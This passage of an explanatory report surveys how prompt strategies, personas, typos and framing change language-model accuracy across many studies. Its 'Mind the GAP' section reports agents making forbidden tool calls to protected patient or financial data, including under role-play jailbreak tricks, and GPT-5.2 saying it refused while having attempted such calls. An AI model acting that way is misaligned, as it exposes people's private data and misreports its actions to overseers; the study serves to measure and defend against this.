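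The limit is a likely cause. With the CoT prompt, Phi-4-Reasoning took an average of 4.8 seconds per reply on ARC, 9.8 on GSM8K and 19.3 on MATH. The time roughly doubled whenever the limit doubled, as it would if nearly every reply ran until the program cut it off. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning shows the same pattern.

As a diagnostic, Manik and Wang also ran a more lenient program that searched the whole reply for a likely answer. The table shows its results for Phi-4-Reasoning, in percent, with zero-shot, CoT and few-shot CoT prompts.

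| Benchmark | Strict program | Lenient program |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 30.3, 29.4, 27.7 | 84.9, 81.9, 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 4.2, 0.8, 2.1 | 45.4, 44.5, 50.8 |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | 3.8, 1.3, 2.9 | 45.0, 40.3, 34.0 |

The model's accuracy on ARC hardly changes with the strategy under strict scoring, but it varies by 39 points under lenient scoring. The lenient figures are rough because a program that searches unfinished text may give credit for an option that the model had mentioned but not yet given as its answer.

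The limits may also explain some of the large gaps for other models. Adding worked examples lowered Gemma-4-26B-A4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.4% to 68.1% and raised its average reply time from 8.9 to 14.3 seconds, so more replies probably hit the limit. On MATH, examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 21.8% to 63.9% and cut its reply time from 13.3 to 11.5 seconds. The short worked solutions may have helped the model finish before reaching the limit, but this is only an inference from the timing.

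In the TruthfulQA data that Manik and Wang first prepared, the correct answer was option A for all 500 items, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. Phi-4-Reasoning scored at least 99.4% with every strategy. Manik and Wang then shuffled the options, so that always answering "A" would score 23.8%, and corrected both the prompt and the program that extracted answers from the replies. On the shuffled items, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 10.0% with the zero-shot prompt and 0.6% with few-shot CoT, and between 89% and 98% of its replies contained no readable answer. The original extraction program had probably picked up a stray "A" from replies that never reached an answer.

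Missing answers also account for much of the remaining strategy sensitivity on TruthfulQA. The last column below shows accuracy among readable answers only, calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and strategy | Accuracy | No readable answer | Accuracy when readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, zero-shot | 66.4% | 12.6% | 76% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, CoT | 47.1% | 43.3% | 83% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, few-shot CoT | 71.4% | 4.2% | 75% |
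| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, zero-shot | 61.8% | 28.2% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, CoT | 40.3% | 50.8% | 82% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, few-shot CoT | 68.1% | 15.5% | 81% |

For Gemma-4-E4B, the CoT prompt has the lowest overall accuracy but the highest accuracy among readable answers, so wrong choices did not cause the 19-point drop. The higher accuracy among readable answers doesn't show that the prompt improved the model's choices, since the questions with readable answers may have been easier. Gemma-4-E2B almost always gave a readable answer, and its three scores are within 3 points of each other.

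### Allowing the model to reason

To test CoT properly on multiple-choice questions, Manik and Wang changed the prompts for 500 ARC items. The new versions allowed up to four short reasoning steps and asked for the answer letter on a separate last line. The table gives the average for four models: Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning.

| Prompt | Letter only | Reasoning allowed |
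|---|---|---|
| CoT | 57.9% | 89.3% |
| Few-shot CoT | 63.8% | 82.3% |

Under the letter-only rule, prompts with examples scored 6 points higher than plain CoT. When the models could reason, prompts with examples averaged 7 points lower than plain CoT, so a single line about the output format reversed the order of the two strategies.

The two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, must have gained the most. The two Gemma models had already scored 85.8% and 87.8% with the letter-only CoT prompt, so together they could gain at most 26 points. The four models gained 126 points in total, so the other two must have gained an average of at least 49 points each.

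Part of the gain came from answers that were easier to extract. With an alternative extraction program, the CoT average rose from 72.9% under the letter-only rule to 92.0% with reasoning allowed, a gain of 19 points instead of 31. Those 19 points could come from better reasoning or from more replies that reached an answer.

Allowing written reasoning doesn't always help this much. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a trial in which each model produced five lines of reasoning per question and a majority vote decided the answer. Only some models could do this reliably. Among those, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% over zero-shot, while the consistency of the answers fell by about 7%.

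Accuracy can also depend on whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with yes-or-no answers. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, most models apart from GPT-4 became very inaccurate, and missing answers explained only part of the drop. When the prompt asked for the answer first, then the reasons, most models tended to become more accurate. Reasons written after the answer can't have influenced it, so this gain must come from the changed wording of the prompt or from the form of the answer.

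### One example compared with none

Manik and Wang did not test one-shot prompts, but two other studies compared zero-shot, one-shot and CoT prompts across many models. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models, ten of them open-weight, on 350 quantum programming exercises. A program ran each reply's code in a simulator and checked what it did, so a correct solution could pass however it was written. The solved examples in the prompts came from introductory topics, to avoid giving away the method for harder exercises.

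| Prompt | Average share of exercises solved |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, default instructions | 55.4% |
| Zero-shot, minimal instructions | 54.0% |
| Zero-shot, detailed instructions | 50.8% |
| One-shot | 56.7% |
| Three examples | 57.1% |
| Five examples | 57.8% |
| Chain-of-thought | 56.3% |

The default zero-shot, one-shot and CoT averages are within 1.3 points of each other, while the three zero-shot versions span 4.6 points, so changing the instructions mattered more than changing the strategy. The instructions differed in more than wording, though, because the detailed ones also prescribed certain software imports and a version number. Cruz-Benito and Faro suspect that these clashed with what the models had learned in training.

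The best strategy varied by model. Among the ten open-weight models, eight did best with examples, GPT-OSS-120B did best with the default zero-shot prompt, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B did best with CoT, at 61.4%. In Manik and Wang's tests, CoT was never the best strategy for the same Gemma model.

Cruz-Benito and Faro conclude that CoT helped three of the 16 models and hurt the other 13. However, they compared each model's CoT score with its best score from six other prompts. If all seven prompts were equally good, CoT would come first by chance for about two of the 16 models and lose for the rest. Against the default zero-shot prompt alone, CoT scored 0.9 points higher on average. Some individual losses are larger, such as 5.4 points for GPT-OSS-20B, but they ran each prompt only once per exercise.

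CoT also led to more code that used undefined names. Across all 16 models, this error caused 245 CoT replies to fail, compared with 61 replies to prompts with five examples. Cruz-Benito and Faro think the models lost track between the reasoning and the program.

The other study shows how many individual results can change while the average stays the same. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models, 11 of them open-weight, on 160 short arguments such as "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers". The models had to decide whether each conclusion followed. Each model ran at three temperatures, giving 6,720 results per strategy. The few-shot prompt contained four examples.

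| Change from zero-shot to | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Results that changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 317 | 284 | 8.9% | −0.5 points |
| Chain-of-thought | 389 | 374 | 11.4% | −0.2 points |
| Few-shot | 786 | 546 | 19.8% | −3.6 points |

Adding one example lowered average accuracy by half a point, from 82.7% to about 82.2%, but 601 results changed. Poddar and colleagues describe the first two rows as "no redistribution" because McNemar's test, the two-prompt version of Cochran's Q, was not significant. Both tests compare only total accuracy. Six of the models averaged above 95% accuracy and had little room to change, so most of the changes came from the other eight.

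Some of these changes may be run-to-run noise, which Poddar and colleagues did not measure separately. Their CoT prompt was flawed in the same way as Manik and Wang's, because it told the model to think step by step and then respond with exactly one word.

In other cases, noise may explain all of the difference between strategies. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports a pilot in which five models answered 20 questions in English and Chinese with five kinds of prompt, three times each. Results varied no more between prompts than between runs. But with 20 questions, one changed answer moves a score by 5 points, so the pilot could easily have missed a moderate effect.

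### Examples and definitions in classification

Adding examples to a prompt can sharply reduce accuracy on text classification, a common use of open-weight models. In *LAMUS* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B classified passages from US court decisions by their role in a legal argument. It scored 65.4% with a zero-shot prompt, 45.8% with a few examples and 75.9% with CoT. Ten further CoT runs averaged 74.7%, so noise can't explain the difference between the strategies.

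*Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes* also reports that examples lowered the accuracy of most general-purpose models. With three examples, 10.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's outputs were invalid. Llama-3.1-70B always gave a valid output, but it labelled most cases positive. It identified 98% of the positive cases and correctly rejected only 34% of the negative ones.

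Examples were more useful in *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues, 2025), a study that aimed to label interviews with Japanese Americans whom the US government had incarcerated during the Second World War. To choose a model and a prompt, the researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-32B and the commercial GPT-4o on 558 sentences that a domain expert had labelled. In separate tasks, the models assigned each sentence to one of six topics, such as military service or life in the camps, and labelled its sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. The study compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts but did not test one-shot or CoT prompts.

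The table gives average F1 scores for the topic task, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets. The basic prompt only lists the topics. The refined prompt adds historical background, keywords and definitions that ChatGPT helped rewrite.

| Model and prompt | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 52.4% (1.0) | 77.8% (3.1) |
| GPT-4o, refined | 83.4% (0.6) | 88.7% (0.9) |
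| Llama-3.3-70B, refined | 83.1% (0.3) | 85.0% (0.1) |

Examples raised GPT-4o's score by 25 points with the basic prompt but only 5 with the refined one. Refining the instructions helped more than adding examples to the basic prompt. As in Pecher and colleagues' tests, examples seem to have helped most where the instructions left the task unclear. With the refined prompt, the two open-weight models gained only about 2 points from examples.

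The effect of examples on sentiment scores depended on the model. Adding them to the same concise prompt raised Qwen's score from 76.5% to 82.7% and Llama's from 81.8% to 82.9%, but lowered GPT-4o's slightly, from 82.3% to 81.7%. Cherukuri and colleagues chose the best combination for each task and used it to label 92,191 sentences.

The standard deviations in this study come from repeated runs, so they don't measure sensitivity to wording. Qwen's zero-shot sentiment score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs of the concise prompt, but a longer prompt with more background lowered the score from 76.5% to 71.6%. In the few-shot runs, Cherukuri and colleagues also rotated which sentences served as examples and which as test items, so those standard deviations also include variation from the choice of sentences.

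A small test set could also explain the standard deviation of 3.1 points that Cherukuri and colleagues take as a sign that basic few-shot prompts are unstable. The five scores for the basic few-shot prompt are all exact multiples of 1/55 (83.64%, for example, is 46 out of 55), so each run seems to have covered only 55 sentences. With so few sentences, changing the test items alone could produce a standard deviation of about 5 points.

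## Frontier and reasoning models: where accuracy holds and where it moves

Many of the large gaps between prompt strategies on open-weight models came from prompts that left no room for reasoning or length limits that cut it short. Commercial reasoning models mostly avoid both problems. On exam questions, their accuracy barely changes with the strategy. It changes more when the question contains typos, and can change much more when the prompt changes what the model is asked to do.

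### Three prompts on a law school test

Ku tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), giving each a minimal, a structured and a letter-only prompt. The structured prompt is a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt because it uses the persona of an LSAT instructor and a step-by-step method. The other two are plain zero-shot prompts. Ku did not test prompts with solved examples.

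The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,037 questions. The last column gives the number of equivalence tests, out of nine, that showed two prompts' accuracy to be within 2 points of each other.

| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 |
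| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 |

GPT-5's range of 0.2 points is about two questions. An instruction to answer with only a letter lowered the accuracy of four open models by an average of 31 points in one of Manik and Wang's tests, but here it changed no model's accuracy by more than half a point. These models had already reasoned before they wrote the letter.

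QwQ-32B had the smallest range, at 0.1 points, but passed only four of the nine tests, probably because more of its individual answers changed between prompts.

The only significant difference on this larger set was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the logical reasoning questions with the structured prompt (p = 0.009). Ku tested eight models on two types of question, so there was about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong even if the prompts made no difference.

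Ku also shuffled the answer options. GPT-5 went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only 5 of the 1,037 questions, and QwQ-32B on 64. Much like the invented model B, the two small distilled models did so far more often, on 308 and 259 questions, although their accuracy moved by less than a point.

Much of this is probably run-to-run noise. When Ku asked each question five times, the six larger models gave the same answer every time on 89% to 95% of the questions, but the small ones did so on only 35% and 45%.

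GPT-5's first answers were wrong on 28 questions, and a majority vote over five answers corrected 18 of them without changing any right answers to wrong ones. This doesn't fit Ku's conclusion that the larger models' errors are deterministic and so can't be corrected by a vote. The first answers scored 97.3%, 1.5 points below GPT-5's score with the minimal prompt in the earlier test. Its accuracy therefore changed more with a new batch of runs than with a change among the three prompts, though the two tests may have used different settings.

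Some of the stability could come from memory, since a model that had memorised the answers would give them under any prompt. The 1,037 questions are old enough to have been in the training data. However, the six larger models scored within 3 points of these results on a 77-question test released in April 2025, after their training data ended.

Turning off thinking had a larger effect than changing the prompt. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. Ku's headline figure of up to 8 points comes from the 77-question test, where Claude Opus 4 answered six fewer questions correctly. On the larger set, almost all of Claude's loss was in logical reasoning, where its accuracy fell 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 in reading comprehension.

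Ku could turn off thinking only in these two models and didn't repeat the three prompts with it off. The study therefore shows that the prompt matters little while the models think, but not whether thinking is the reason.

### Repeated runs on harder questions

GPT-5 missed only about 12 of the 1,037 LSAT questions, so few of them were borderline for it. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used harder questions. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are not reasoning models, on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. It put every question to each model 100 times with each of four prompts, for 19,800 answers per prompt and model.

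With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered about 47% of the questions correctly in most of the 100 runs, 36% in at least 90 runs, and 30% in all 100. So it was usually right but sometimes wrong on roughly one question in six, even though the prompt never changed and the temperature was 0.

Removing the line that specified the reply format lowered the share of questions answered correctly in every run by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini, but the share answered correctly in most runs hardly changed. The format line may have made the models' choices more consistent or made their answers easier for a program to extract. An evaluator who asked each question once could easily miss this effect or misjudge its size.

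Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The choice of phrase changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so noise can't explain either result. But these effects largely cancelled out over the whole test. Ordering GPT-4o to answer raised the share of questions it got right in most runs by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The same phrase lowered GPT-4o-mini's share by 6.6 points, a significant drop. A developer therefore could not have predicted which phrase would help, even for two models from the same company.

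Two later reports from the group included reasoning models, with each question run 25 times at a temperature of 1. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tests eight additions to a plain prompt, including the offer of a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. The five models were o4-mini (a reasoning model), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two versions of Gemini Flash. They answered the GPQA questions and 100 ten-option engineering questions from MMLU-Pro.

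Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were significant. The two Gemini models accounted for 14 of these and o4-mini for the other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had none, so a model doesn't need built-in reasoning to stay stable under this kind of addition to the prompt.

One prompt put the question inside an email that threatened to shut the model down, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question, which explains some of their results. The largest gain, almost 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, came from a story about earning money for a mother's cancer treatment. No other model showed a comparable gain from it.

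The report also describes swings of up to 36 points on individual questions, but these are weaker evidence than the swings in the first report. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 runs can easily differ by 28 points by chance. The GPQA test alone involved almost 8,000 such comparisons, so some swings of 36 points would probably appear even if the additions had no effect.

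*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) examines personas, such as "You are a world-class expert in Physics". On GPQA, no expert persona reliably improved any of six models, whether or not the expertise matched the question. This agrees with Ku's result for the LSAT instructor. On 300 MMLU-Pro questions, all five expert personas improved Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a gain of 8.9 points for the engineering expert, but none significantly improved the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

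Personas could still hurt performance, including that of reasoning models. On GPQA, o4-mini became less accurate when the prompt described it as a layperson, a young child or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of its 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. In both cases the model seems to have followed the instruction. Telling a model to be a toddler changes the task, so a lower score doesn't show that the model is fragile.

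### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The Wharton and LSAT prompts leave the question itself intact, but in *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues changed the question as well. They made 15 kinds of edits to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. Some edits introduced errors such as typos, extra spaces or missing minor words like "of". Others padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks, added text such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. They set GPT-5's reasoning effort to minimal and ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, apparently without extended thinking.

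The table shows how many points of average accuracy each model lost to the most harmful edit of each kind when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added text | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
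| Average of the four | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 |

The commercial models lost little accuracy from padding, which hurt Llama-3.1-8B the most, but damaged words lowered their accuracy about as much as that of the open models. The table counts only the worst edit of each kind, so it overstates the typical loss. Across all 15 edits, Claude lost an average of 1.5 points and GPT-5 lost 4.1.

There were also far more typos than most people make, even in a hurry. Each word had a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling. The questions remained answerable, though. A judge model checked 2,400 examples of the edits most likely to destroy information and found only five that lacked something essential.

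Ten very different edits, from paraphrasing the question to putting spaces around punctuation, each lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.6 to 5.7 points. The punctuation edit lowered Claude's by only 0.2 points. Padding, however, left GPT-5's accuracy almost unchanged. The similar drops may have a shared cause other than the edits, such as a setting that differed between batches of runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they can't rule this out.

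Without any edits, Qwen3-32B averaged 81.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 78.6% and GPT-5 at 74.0%. This order is also surprising, so some of the commercial models' errors may come from the set-up or from answers the marking program couldn't read.

Romanou and colleagues attribute just over a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results to the prompt, and about half for most of the open models. These shares include run-to-run noise. They also depend on which prompt edits the evaluator chooses, so harsher typos would raise them.

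Asking for written reasoning helped only a little. Romanou and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompts with ordinary ones on Claude Opus 4.5, adding typos and extra spaces and removing minor words. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Clean | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CoT | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With CoT | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

CoT therefore removed about 15% of the drop. These accuracies aren't comparable with the 78.6% above, partly because this analysis left out questions whose answers the program couldn't extract. If the edits also made answers harder to extract, leaving those questions out would make the drop look smaller than it was.

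Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects accuracy only if the edits don't damage the reasoning. A judge model rated the reasoning about 2 points lower out of 100 on edited prompts, and higher ratings were associated with correct answers. However, the judge had access to the correct answer, so its ratings may partly reflect whether the reasoning reached that answer.

Open-weight models lost far more accuracy when they had to write code. On HumanEval, damaged words reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run even when the logic was right.

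Solved examples didn't reliably protect the open models from changes in the prompt either. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points without examples and by 27.3 points with them. Zhuo and colleagues had found that examples made answers less sensitive to wording, so the benefit seems to depend on what changes in the prompt.

### Why accuracy holds in one test and falls in the other

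The prompt appears to have almost no effect on GPT-5's performance on the LSAT, but the model loses several points in *Brittlebench*. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | LSAT | *Brittlebench* |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions around the question | Mostly the question itself |
| GPT-5's reasoning | On | Minimal |
| GPT-5's accuracy before the change | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Reported effect | Difference between prompts | Drop under the worst edit of each kind |

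Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that a model's sensitivity depends heavily on how the prompt is changed. With the same reasoning settings throughout the main test, Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points to paraphrases and 1.0 to a persona, but 6.5 to extra spaces within the text. This difference fits Liu and Chu's finding that typing errors usually moved a small model's hidden state further than synonyms did. Ku's prompts resemble the paraphrases and persona, which had the smaller effects.

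It is less clear whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to typos. Minimal reasoning probably made GPT-5 weaker overall, since turning thinking off lowered its LSAT score by more than 3 points, but that drop doesn't measure sensitivity to typos. CoT prompts did little to protect Claude, but prompting a model to reason may not work as well as reasoning learned in training. Settling this would require testing GPT-5 on the same misspelt questions at minimal and high effort, which neither study did.

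GPT-5's LSAT score was also so high that a different prompt could raise it by at most 1.2 points. The score could have fallen much further, so the fact that no prompt lowered it is evidence of stability, but only on questions that the model finds easy. GPT-5 failed to give five identical answers on roughly 7% of the LSAT questions. If a model is unsure about 7% of the questions and an edit spoils a tenth of those answers, it loses 0.7 points. If it is unsure about half the questions, the same edit takes away 5 points. A model that looks stable on an easy test can therefore look sensitive on a harder one.

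A developer can infer little about a harder task from a small range on an easy exam. Both tests also used models from 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

### Instructions that change what an agent does

Exams test whether a model finds the right answer. An agent is a model that can also act through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as search a database or send a file. It therefore also has to decide whether to act. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested how instructions affect that decision in six models.

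The models worked with simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios designed to get the models to retrieve data they should not have accessed, such as patients' records. Some scenarios used known tricks, like asking the model to play a character who ignores the rules, and others used a direct request.

Cartagena and Teixeira used three versions of the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. The neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety version added that the model should check whether an action was authorised and explain any refusal. The third instead told it to call tools proactively and always gather information first. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of about 750 attempts in which the model made no forbidden tool call.

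| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

These ranges are far larger than any that Ku found, but the three prompts give the models different instructions. A developer who adds a safety rule wants the model to behave differently, and the rule raised GPT-5.2's score 42 points above its neutral-prompt score, out of a total range of 57. A model that ignored the rule would have had a smaller range but been more dangerous. The drop from the neutral to the tool-encouraging prompt, 15 points for GPT-5.2 and 6 for Claude, is more worrying because the tool-encouraging prompt never authorised access to protected data.

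Cartagena and Teixeira read Claude's small range as a sign that training, more than the prompt, makes it safe, but their data suggest that its advantage came mostly from using tools less often. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of attempts, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. When they counted only attempts with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for all six models. Claude's lower tool use could be a drawback in an application that needs tools.

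The same distinction explains DeepSeek's strange result. Encouraging it to use tools raised the share of attempts with no tool call from 7% to 35%. Among attempts with a tool call, the share without a forbidden call varied by only 8 points across the three prompts, compared with 29 points among all attempts.

A smaller change to the request had less effect. In half the attempts the user named the tool or dataset, and in the other half only the goal. With the neutral prompt, this made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose share of attempts without forbidden calls was 10 points lower when the request named the tool. For that model, naming the tool increased forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in three fields but reduced them by 19 points in human resources.

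Models' replies often didn't match their actions. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply 266 times, but in 211 of these cases it had also attempted a forbidden call. An evaluator comparing prompts by replies alone would have counted these 211 cases as safe. The safety prompt reduced the mismatches, but 219 remained across the six models.

The study doesn't measure whether the safety prompt makes the models less useful. Cartagena and Teixeira included harmless requests as a control, but used them to count false alarms, not to check whether the models completed the task, so a prompt that made a model refuse everything would have scored 100%.

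### Framing and patients' own words

Investment analysts also use models for judgements that have no answer key. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, examines whether positive or negative framing changes such judgements. The researchers sent each of nine OpenAI models 900 prompts covering ten invented situations. In one situation, the prompt described the same annual figures as either 77% client retention or 23% churn (the share of clients who left), according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026).

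The two descriptions are arithmetically equivalent, so a model that rates them differently is inconsistent even if nobody knows the right rating. Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on client retention and drawdown (the fall in an investment's value from its peak). The Institute's summary reports no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the differences are large enough to change an investment decision.

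Explaining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce the effect. Giving both descriptions together worked best, presumably because the prompt was no longer one-sided. This also adds content to the prompt, even though the second description follows from the first. All nine models came from one company and the cases were hypothetical, so results could differ for other models or real investment work.

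Patients and doctors may describe the same illness very differently. *Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of 120 ear, nose and throat cases, 80 from outpatients at two university hospitals and 40 from published case reports. ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received each case in both formal medical terms and lay language, and two specialists graded the replies.

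The patient versions led to lower scores for medical history, symptoms and the main diagnosis (p < 0.001 for each). These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the differences, which Yesil doesn't report. Rigid scoring is also an unlikely cause, since specialists read the replies and their grades agreed well.

These cases were much harder for the models than the LSAT. The models got the main diagnosis right in 54.6% of the moderately complex cases and 28.7% of the complex ones. With accuracy this low, many answers were probably uncertain enough that a change in the description could make them right or wrong.

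Yesil concludes that health systems should have clinicians structure the prompts instead of passing patients' descriptions straight to a model. The result suggests caution with tools that patients use on their own. But a physician's description may differ from a patient's in content as well as wording, since it can include findings the patient doesn't know about and leave out complaints that don't matter. If the patient's version lacks a finding that the diagnosis depends on, even a model completely insensitive to wording would do worse with it.

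## What it costs to find and keep a good prompt

The best strategy and wording depend on the model and the task, so a developer usually has to test several prompts to find a good one. Testing requires model calls and labelled items. The best prompt may cost more to run than the old one, and the developer may have to repeat the tests after changing models.

### Calls, tokens and money

Suppose the shop that sorts product reviews tests three strategies, each in ten wordings, on 500 labelled reviews, and sends every prompt five times. It would make 3 × 10 × 500 × 5 = 75,000 calls for each model.

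Commercial services charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, and output costs more than input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The table assumes 200 tokens for the instruction and review, 150 more for a solved example and 20 more for a request to reason.

| Strategy | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call | Cost of 25,000 calls |
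|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 200 | 10 | $6.25 |
| One-shot | 350 | 10 | $10.00 |
| Chain-of-thought | 220 | 300 | $43.00 |

The total is about $59, and chain-of-thought accounts for nearly three quarters of it. Anthropic's discount for batches of requests that can wait would halve the bill. Sending each prompt once instead of five times would cut the undiscounted total to about $12, and little would be lost if the shop still repeats a few prompts to measure noise.

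Models that reason under every prompt cost far more to test. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) asked models for the best move in chess puzzles, a reply of about a dozen tokens. The table shows how many tokens each call used with the same short prompt.

| Model | Output tokens per call | Cost of 1,000 calls | Seconds per call | Puzzles solved |
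|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | $0.17 | 0.7 | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | $1.92 | 20.9 | 31.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | $1.68 | 86.2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | $9.16 | 5.9 | 55.4% |

Nearly all of Luna's output was reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists Luna at only $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, but 75,000 calls like these would cost $144, compared with $13 for Flash Lite. Making the calls one after another would take 18 days with Luna and 14 hours with Flash Lite, though a developer can send many at once.

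The most capable models cost even more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the model wrote 1,500 tokens per reply, including its thinking, the shop's 75,000 calls would cost about $4,650.

### Labels, and why the best score is too high

Someone also has to label the 500 reviews. At a minute each, that takes more than eight hours and will probably cost more than the calls to Haiku. Using fewer labels saves money but makes it more likely that the chosen prompt scored well only by chance.

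Suppose 30 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and the shop tests each on 200 reviews. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 30 scores will on average be about 2.04 standard errors above the true value, or about 86%. The apparent gain of 6 points is entirely selection error, also called the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that picking the highest score favours prompts that happened to do well on that sample.

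Testing every prompt on the same items reduces the error, because a sample of unusually hard reviews then lowers all 30 scores together. Only items that some prompts get right and others get wrong can produce a false winner. If d is the share of items on which two prompts differ in correctness, and N is the number of items, the average overstatement for 30 equally good prompts is roughly

2.04 × √(d/2N)

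If two prompts are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on 32% of items, which gives the 6-point overstatement above. If this happens on only 8% of items, the overstatement is 2.9 points and the best prompt appears to score about 83%.

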